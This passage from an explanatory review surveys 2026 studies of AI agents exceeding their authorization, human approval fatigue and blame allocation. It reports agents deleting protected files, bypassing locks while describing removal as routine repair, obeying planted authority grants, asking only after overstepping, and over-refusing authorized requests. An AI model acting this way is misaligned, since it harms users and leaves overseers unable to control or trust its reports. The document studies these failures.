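Whether agents completed their tasks did not predict whether they stayed within their authorization. They overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed and 19.7% of those they didn't, and the correlation between completion and overstepping across the 24 configurations was zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of their tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average rate of overstepping and GLM 5.3 had the highest. In one unfinished run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target figure in the user's workspace. It searched the home directory outside that workspace, read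 a private finance file, and ran out of steps.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra thinking could help an agent notice a boundary or find a way past one, but the experiment can't show which happened in either model.

Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks with different stakes to see whether agents hold back when an overstep would do damage. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than a third of all oversteps occurred in tasks without direct harm, and a test that scored only harm would have missed them.

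The clearest difference was that agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%), across 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of trigger (p = 0.002). A plausible explanation is that providers have trained their models to distrust commands hidden in documents, whereas a slow approval procedure doesn't look like an attack. The lower rate shouldn't reassure the shop much, because an attacker can choose an expensive action.

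Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. If each run had an independent 19% chance of an overstep, about 47% of these sets of three would include at least one, but only 24.3% did. The same agent therefore tends to overstep repeatedly on some tasks and stay within its authority on others. A few trial runs of a particular job should show a designer many of the problems that job will cause.

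### Runs in which the agent asked first

Agents consulted the simulated principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. Oversteps were less frequent in runs with a consultation for every model, at both effort levels and in every harness. After adjusting for model, harness, effort and domain, the odds of an overstep were 40% lower in runs with a consultation (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

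Asking probably kept agents in bounds in some runs, but the results don't establish that it does so in general, because nobody assigned agents at random to ask or not to ask. In a run where the model happens to be cautious, it may ask more questions and overstep less without one causing the other. The task also affects whether an agent asks, since an ambiguous phrase gives it a reason to, while an agent that has already lost a rule in a long file has no reason to ask about it. The adjustment didn't include the type of trigger, so it can't correct for this. A better test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a way to contact the principal.

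The order of events further weakens the causal reading. Agents asked at least one question in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped. In 214 of these, every question came after the first overstep. In another 63, every question came before it and the agent overstepped anyway, perhaps because it had asked about something else.

Excluding the 214 runs in which the agent asked too late would make deferral look more effective than the evidence supports. The overstep rate among the remaining runs is about 5% (99 of 2,034). But an agent that oversteps on its second step has had almost no time to ask, so the exclusion removes early oversteps from the group that asked.

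The simulated principal was also unusually reliable. It had a list of forbidden actions and instructions to refuse any proposal that matched one, whatever reason the agent gave. It answered every message from the agent and never got tired. Its catch rate, d in the earlier formula, was close to 1 for any forbidden action the agent proposed. Human reviewers miss things, and experiments have measured how much they miss.

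This principal never volunteered a warning. If the agent asked only which forum to search, the principal answered that question and didn't mention posting, whereas a human might well have added "but don't post anything". Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real principals before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit.

Late questions can also obscure who was responsible. If the refund agent pays $350 and then asks the clerk whether that was all right, the log will contain a question and an answer. Someone who reads it without checking the times could conclude that the clerk had a chance to stop the payment.

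### What happens when the scope is spelled out

The agents in AuthorizationBench had to infer the limits of their authority. An earlier paper, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), tested what changes when the prompt states those limits. Its benchmark generator, OverEager-Gen, produces harmless programming tasks with traps nearby. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old settings file containing the only copy of some production passwords. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

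Fixed rules check whether each run triggered a trap, for example whether the password file disappeared, so no language model acts as judge. The rules tend to be stricter than human reviewers. In a sample of 50 runs, they caught all 19 that the reviewers considered oversteps, but also flagged 6 that the reviewers thought defensible.

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 hand-picked scenarios, identical except that only one included a block headed "Scope of consent". They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

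| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with scope stated | Overstepped with statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where GLM-4.6 went from no oversteps to 13 in 76 scenarios. The effect appears in all three models and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which varied the prompt's style, the number of files and other features at once. There GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary, 12.2% with a hint in an accompanying file and 11.8% with an explicit statement of what was out of scope. The 2.6-point difference between no boundary and an explicit statement isn't statistically significant. Qu and colleagues regard the larger figure as an upper bound for scenarios that are especially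 sensitive to the statement. Results on the small set also varied more between rounds. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of its scenarios in one round and 6.6% in another.

### Following a limit or matching its words

In the paired result, adding one paragraph that stated the agent's scope removed most of the oversteps. Qu and colleagues argue, however, that a stated scope changes the task from inferring a boundary to matching the prompt's wording, so a low overstep rate with the statement is little evidence of the agent's judgment without it.

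The results fit both readings. A new employee told to delete only the two junk files would also do better than one told to tidy up, and that wouldn't show he was only matching words. To tell the readings apart, an experiment would need limits whose purpose covers a situation that their wording does not, as with the manager's cap and the voucher. None of these studies tests exactly that, but some later ones come close.

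Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, asked agents to edit a file that turned out to be locked. When no rule covered locked files, three models each bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The models may have taken the lock for a fault. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a deliberate protection, removed it and described the step as a routine repair, so a user skimming the log would have taken the removal for maintenance.

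Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, though the rule named exactly what they had been doing. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and concluded, "I need to work around it". The tent refund case is similar, with a spending cap instead of a file lock.

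An agent could also score well on tests like these by being overly cautious. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with 135 pairs of requests that differ in one fact about authority. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to forward a client's contact list. The agent should comply if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. An agent passes only if it handles both requests correctly.

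Ten models refused 40% of the unauthorized requests when they had no information about authority, and 86% when the prompt listed what the user could do and labeled who had written each document. The share of pairs in which they got both requests right rose from 5.8% to 49%. General caution can't explain that increase, so models use a stated limit to separate cases that otherwise look identical. They still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. In a sample of those failures, the most common stated reason was that the material was sensitive, as in "this is HR data", even though the user had permission.

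Some of the results favor the word-matching interpretation. When Siu and colleagues planted a false grant of authority inside a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs, despite an instruction to trust only labels added by the harness. Six of the ten models never followed a false grant, while DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of the 15 it encountered.

Agents are also less likely to obey a clear limit when it blocks their goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking a plainly stated scope. Depending on the model, agents broke it in 13% to 66% of runs, and formal wording did not consistently work better than a casual message. Caldwell and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, since most real jobs have a permitted way to finish. A refund agent usually has one too, but on a $350 claim the permitted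 way is to stop and ask.

Together, the experiments suggest that most current models respect a rule that names the action they are considering, but nobody yet knows how far this extends to actions the rule doesn't name. That is enough reason for the shop to write down its limits. Stating a limit takes almost no effort, so a manager who leaves one out has a weaker excuse if the agent oversteps it than she would have had before these results. A deployer who relies on a good test score should check whether the test's prompts stated the limits, since her own instructions may not.

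### Harnesses that pause and harnesses that carry on

Qu and colleagues also compared four coding harnesses running the same models. They describe OpenHands as asking before it continues, and Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as permissive. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than the others did, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less.

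The researchers conclude that the harness matters more than the model, and they attribute this to permissive handling of approvals. Their data support the conclusion, at least for these scenarios, but the explanation is doubtful because they switched off interactive confirmation for the tests. Human review therefore can't account for the low rate in OpenHands. Its instructions or the way it divides up the work may have made the models more careful.

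In *SNARE*, a second study from much the same team, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same four harnesses with five models, 500 times for each combination. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. This time OpenHands had the highest rate, which makes the comparison even less certain.

| Harness | Range over three models in OverEager-Gen | Average over five models in SNARE |
|---|---|---|
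| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 36.2% |

The models are not all the same, but Sonnet 4.6 appears in both studies. In OpenHands, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%.

SNARE differs from the earlier benchmark in ways that raise the figure. It runs more tests on the kinds of scenario that have already produced the most oversteps. It adds pressure to each prompt or folder, such as an urgent deadline, a claimed message from an executive, or bait files. It also counts a run as an overstep if the agent adds or removes any file it wasn't asked to, even if the user would have welcomed the change. That last rule may account for most of the total. In the logs that recorded only traps, average rates were between 1.6% and 6.5%.

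The file rule also makes one alarming result hard to interpret. In five scenarios that explicitly forbade the risky action, every combination of harness and model tested on them was flagged for overstepping. The same happened in several scenarios that explicitly allowed the action. Because agents were flagged with or without permission, the flags are weak evidence about whether agents respect limits.

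Qu and colleagues call 19.51% an elicitation rate, which measures how often their method can provoke an overstep, and don't present it as the rate in everyday work. Its closeness to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is a coincidence, because the two studies used different tasks, models and definitions of an overstep.

### From tempting tasks to ordinary work

Every task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains a pressure taken or adapted from a known failure. The results therefore don't support, for ordinary tasks, their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorized. The shop's agent handles 300 refunds a day. It would overstep about 58 times a day if the benchmark's 19.2% rate applied to every refund, but about once a day if only one refund in fifty put it under that kind of pressure. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such pressure occurs.

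The choice of tasks can affect the measured rate of overreach more than any other factor. In Lim and Neo's experiments, the same model might overstep 1% of the time when a colleague's password lay nearby and 94% of the time when a file was locked. About 70% of their sessions received the lowest possible score for overreach, but a researcher who tested only locked files would report that agents almost always overstep.

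To make their tests more like real work, Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had a simulated user continue it. A language model then compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time and scenarios invented from scratch 29%. Realism matters because a model that suspects a test may behave differently, and nobody knows in which direction. However, Lim and Neo steered each session towards a temptation, so their rates aren't everyday rates either.

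Short runs miss failures that develop slowly. AuthorizationBench stops an agent after five minutes or 35 turns, which is too short to reproduce the week in which the professor's calendar agent neglected her students. It is also too short to show an agent losing its instructions when the harness summarizes a long conversation, or a clerk who reads every question at the start of the day but is approving them all by the end.

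A sandbox also lacks the informal permissions of a workplace. At some companies everyone posts to the forum from the boss's account with the boss's approval, but this would still count as an overstep under the contract. The test could equally miss real oversteps, because offices have unwritten rules that aren't on any list of forbidden actions.

The shop can estimate how often its own agent exceeds its authority more accurately than any published benchmark can. It could replay last month's claims with the agent disconnected from the real payment service and the clerk answering questions as she normally would. The designer would then count the orders on which refunds passed $200 before the clerk had seen the claim. Most of the claims would be routine, so the result would cover the ordinary cases that these benchmarks leave out.

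## Experiments on human approval and on who gets blamed

If the shop replays last month's claims, the clerk will answer the agent's questions as she normally does, mistakes included. The simulated principal in AuthorizationBench had instructions to refuse every forbidden action an agent proposed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which real people behaved very differently.

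### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command had no effect.

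Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the late group may have contained more people who click through quickly. Even the early figure is very low, below the 20% that Turan's simulated reviewer caught when most tired.

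Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate didn't change with session length. Anthropic's totals are enough to calculate how often the classifier and the users agreed.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
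|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A second check by people like these testers would have added almost nothing. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the sessions with the most frequent blocks end up with the weaker reviewer. The user may pay more attention at that point, since the change of mode is a warning, but the experiment didn't test that.

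### What a test with only dangerous commands leaves out

Anthropic sells Claude Code, which includes the classifier, and published these figures to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Researchers with no commercial interest in the product should repeat the experiment.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had no code or customer data to lose and probably took less care than an engineer about to change her own production database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

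Their expertise is unclear too. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in a chart caption. This matters because a person who can't tell what a command does has little basis for refusing it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constant prompting. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden instructions.

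A more serious gap is that the experiment included no safe commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands. It does say that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this problem with matched cases, much as SudoBench does. The matched cases differ only in the evidence of authorization, so a reviewer that always approves or always rejects gets half of them wrong. For the shop, such a test would present the same $350 refund twice, once with the clerk's approval on file and once without.

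### 910 approvals in the log

If the commands had been real, a log of these sessions would have accurately listed 910 people as having approved a dangerous one. If the log also kept the prompt each person saw, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder does, it would be evidence against the testers, because the command was clearly visible. They could have refused it, and anyone who understood it could have foreseen the harm.

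When 86% of people make the same mistake, the procedure is probably much to blame. Anyone who asks a person to answer dozens of prompts in the middle of a job can expect most of the answers to be automatic, and since August 2026 there has been a published figure to support that expectation. A log entry that gives only a name and the word "approved" makes the approver look like the only cause. To see that the answers were automatic, an investigator would need the log to also record how many prompts each person had already answered, how long each answer took and how often anyone refused.

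Replacing the user with a classifier also changes the record of who approved each command. No human would have approved the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so questions about them would go to whoever switched on auto mode and to Anthropic, which built it.

Agent benchmarks tend to obscure how much depends on the person asked to approve an action. *MasDrift* (2026), which tests teams of agents, replaces the live user with a small program that consents to every request for confirmation, then recalculates the results as if every request had been refused. One of its scoring methods counts a request for confirmation as a successful interception whatever happens afterwards. That score is best read as the share of dangerous actions that reach a person. If reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, about 86 of every 100 dangerous actions intercepted this way would still go ahead.

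The shop shouldn't assume that its clerk catches 13.6% of false claims, because reviewing refunds is different from reviewing shell commands. But if she did, an agent using the earlier formula would ask about a $350 claim only when the chance of fraud exceeded about 15%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier research, offers an explanation for results like these. The user of an agent wants his task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe, and every refusal delays the task. After enough prompts he stops reading them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The paper also argues that people who supervise an automated process get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at spotting the process's errors. Its proposed remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and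 adding deliberate friction at important moments. The clerk has one advantage over a programmer, because she isn't waiting for the refund herself.

### Approving a plan or reviewing finished work

Asking a person to approve every action is only one way to supervise an agent. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants, who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they structured delegation and how closely they involved the person.

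The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure, and contexts differed most clearly in how much people trusted the agent. Participants' comments suggested that whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment. With only 48 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in correction.

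A plan would have helped in the tent case. With a separate prompt for each payment, the clerk sees $175 and then $175 again, and both look ordinary. A plan that reads "refund $350 in two payments of $175" shows her the split. She would still need the harness to check that the payments match the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do.

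The clerk could also review each refund after the agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge completed work. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

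Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Typing speed and mouse movement didn't distinguish the tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they missed it, but pauses did. People spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in those where they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks they got right, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into the repair. The clerk's clicks would therefore be poor evidence to a shop that she had reviewed something, and asking her how confident she felt wouldn't help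 much either.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task whose checks had failed, they fixed 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that occasional visible failures won't keep a reviewer alert for long.

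### How responsible an overseer feels

An approval step is also supposed to make somebody responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether overseers still feel responsible when software has narrowed their choices. The 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen listed six actions in each emergency, and an AI system grayed out those it judged unsafe. Depending on the group, six, four, two or one remained available. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

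People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no detectable difference among those three groups. The effect was large, with the number of options accounting for roughly 35% of the variation in people's ranked answers, based on the reported test statistic. The single-option group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation.

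The responsibility they disclaimed didn't clearly pass to anyone else. Ratings of the developer stayed about the same in every group. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI system, but its results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

The single-option group also made the best decisions, because the AI had in effect decided for them. Removing only some of the bad options did not measurably improve accuracy. A designer who wants the safety benefit may therefore have to give up the overseer's sense of responsibility, which is one reason to have an overseer.

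Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and it couldn't save the drone. The clerk with a green button has more control than the participants did if her refusal stops a payment. If the manager overrules every refusal after the customer complains, her choice has about as little effect as theirs did.

### A human partner and an AI partner

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied how people divide responsibility within a pair. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who handled loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. An audit then found the pair responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't show who had caused it. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to set the employee's share of the responsibility,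 and the partner got the rest. In some versions the employee was someone else, and in others participants imagined being the employee.

The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Participants | Employee | Share with a human partner | Share with an AI partner | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
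| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 51 | about 65 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Oneself | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |
| 4 | | Someone else | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |

The employee got a larger share of the blame with an AI partner every time, including when participants were assigning it to themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the effect. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

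They also didn't preregister the studies, though they have published the data. A bigger limitation is that the slider splits responsibility only between the AI and the employee. A participant who blamed the bank for its lending rules, or the company that sold the AI, had no way to say so.

### Who chose the harmful method

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a separate scale for each party, so blaming one didn't require excusing another. In the stories, a user works with an AI system that ends up hacking bank accounts for money. About 160 people read one of three versions, which differed in who had chosen what. Because each person rated both parties, the effect size here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varied between people.

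| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the user (0–100) | Blame for the AI (0–100) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

In the middle version, where the user set only an innocent goal, people blamed the AI more. A separate study of 50 people found the same. The tent refund resembles this version, since the manager wanted claims settled and the model chose to split the refund into two payments. The comparison is limited, though, because hacking is a crime and splitting a refund is not.

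When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose hacking, the human received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same choice before the swap. People evidently blame a human more than an AI for the same decision.

Participants blamed the user less when the story included other parties. In one study, a developer had skipped the security tests that might have revealed the danger. Blame for the user fell, even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, and blame for the AI barely changed. In another study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user in the middle version fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The way a company describes its system could apparently affect how much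 people blame its customers.

### When jurors can't blame the AI

People may blame an AI system for harm, but it can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign that blame once they learn that the AI isn't a legal person. In this preregistered experiment, 199 US participants acted as jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm and divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that built and ran it, and the AI. They then divided the fault again with the AI excluded.

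In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full and, without asking him, deletes data it assumes is out of date. Most of it belongs to a neighbor's business, which loses $100,000. Jurors gave the AI some of the fault in 37% of the allocations for this story. One gave it 65% because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate share. Another juror blamed the AI for the deletion but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

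Across all four stories, 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault at least once. In 71 of the 97 allocations that did so (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in the second round, when jurors divided fault without the AI. If jurors had treated the AI's fault as the company's, that share would have gone to the company. For example, one juror first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, this juror gave 25% to the victim, 45% to the user and only 30% to the company.

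The 73% figure assumes that the company should take on the AI's entire share of fault. A juror might reasonably scale up the other three shares in proportion instead. By that standard, fault shifted toward the victim or user in 26 of 95 allocations, or 27%. Some of those shifts may also reflect people changing their minds, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

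In a final round, some jurors learned about legal rules with thresholds, where a small change in the percentages of blame can eliminate the victim's compensation or make the company liable for nearly all of it. Only 10 of 258 allocations crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned gentler rules. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. The jurors worked alone and all had a university degree, so a real jury that deliberates together might behave differently.

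### Do these results conflict?

Overseers with only one option felt less responsible for a drone crash, while people with an AI partner were held more responsible for a bad loan. In three of the four loan studies, some or all participants judged themselves, and they too held themselves more responsible when they had an AI partner. So asking people about themselves rather than about others doesn't seem to explain the difference.

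Faas and colleagues kept the AI in every group and varied how much the human could choose, while Nyilasy and colleagues kept the human's job the same and replaced a human partner with an AI. A clerk working with an AI could easily show both effects, taking more responsibility than she would beside a human colleague but less than she would if she had a real choice.

Carro and Lagnado's finding that people often blame the AI more than the user is also consistent with the loan studies. Their participants were told that the AI chose the crime, whereas the loan story leaves open who made the error. Across all three sets of experiments, people assign more responsibility to whoever seems to have had a free choice. They also seem to assume that a human had a free choice unless they are told otherwise.

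In the fourth loan study, participants held a stranger more responsible than themselves. With an AI partner, they gave the stranger 64 points and themselves 56. The gap was about as wide with a human partner, at 55 and 45. The clerk should therefore expect other people to hold her somewhat more responsible than she feels, whether or not she works with an AI. However, the errors were imagined, and participants didn't risk a job or a lawsuit by accepting some of the responsibility.

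### How far the experiments support the crumple-zone claim

The loan studies support part of Elish's claim that operators absorb the blame for a system's failure, since people held the human more responsible when the human's partner was an AI and the facts were unclear. The juror experiment supports another part, because blame that people had assigned to a machine didn't all go to the company behind it. Nguyen and colleagues note the similarity to crumple zones, but much of that blame went to victims, who weren't operators.

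By contrast, Carro and Lagnado's results show that people don't automatically blame the nearest human. The user was the human closest to the hacking, but people blamed the user less than the AI that chose it, and less still when the story included a careless developer. People may blame the nearest human more often when the story doesn't mention the developer, as is common in early news reports of an accident.

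None of these experiments tests the central part of Elish's claim, that blame stays with operators even when they had little control. Faas and colleagues varied control but asked only the overseers. The studies of outsiders' judgments didn't vary how much an approver could see or do, and none of their stories included a log entry with the approver's name on it.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run using the example of the shop's clerk. Observers would read that she approved a false $350 claim, then divide the blame among her, the manager, the designer, the shop's owner and the AI company. Some would read that she had the photographs and ten minutes to decide. Others would read that she saw only an amount and a green button, after 60 earlier requests that day. If her share of the blame were nearly the same in both versions, she would be in the position Elish describes.

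## Usage data, user studies and incidents from deployed agents

Most people in these experiments judged invented stories or worked on somebody else's code. Records of agents in everyday use show how people behave when their own files and money are involved. However, nobody controls the conditions, and companies that sell agents own much of the data.

### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

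Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. When the study appeared in February, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users did this about 20% of the time when they had run fewer than 50 sessions, and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions.

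Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median is around 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets both trends as one change of habit, in which users go from checking each action in advance, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

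The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and noted that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt 9% of turns and let the rest run to the end. Only about a third of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical context. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they provide such help in roughly 3% of turns. That could be enough if the agent handles the other turns well, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how well it handles them.

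The trends have more ordinary explanations too. People who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Because manual approval was the default, some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they had always disliked.

Humans also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among agents built by other companies, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on the analytics company's own data, similarly reports low supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns.

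Anthropic's figures cover only its own customers, and software work makes up nearly half of the actions by outside companies' agents. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations. In their checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates are probably lower. But a company might also review its agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

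Anthropic could study other companies' agents only one action at a time, because it has no reliable way to link their actions into sessions. The refund agent's split refund would therefore appear in this data as two ordinary payments of $175.

### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by the reason for stopping. The table lists the most common reasons.

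| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
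| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When the agent stopped, it was requesting approval only about one time in nine. In most of the other cases, it lacked something the user could supply, such as a preference or a test result. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

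Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The model itself chose to make most of these stops, so a shop that relies on them has not set its own deferral condition. If the next version of the model asks less often, the shop may not notice until the change affects its accounts.

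### Prompts, plans and allow-rules

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, had put the figure at 93%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

The evidence that people approve commands carelessly comes from the experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command and most approved it. A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and should be approved.

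Many users have stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can itself run nearly anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

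The product's default setting required a human to approve each action, but users' settings files allowed exceptions. A log entry of "manual approval" is therefore not enough to establish that somebody approved a particular command. An investigator would also need the user's rules as they stood that day.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm in the two modes, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

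Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the actions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

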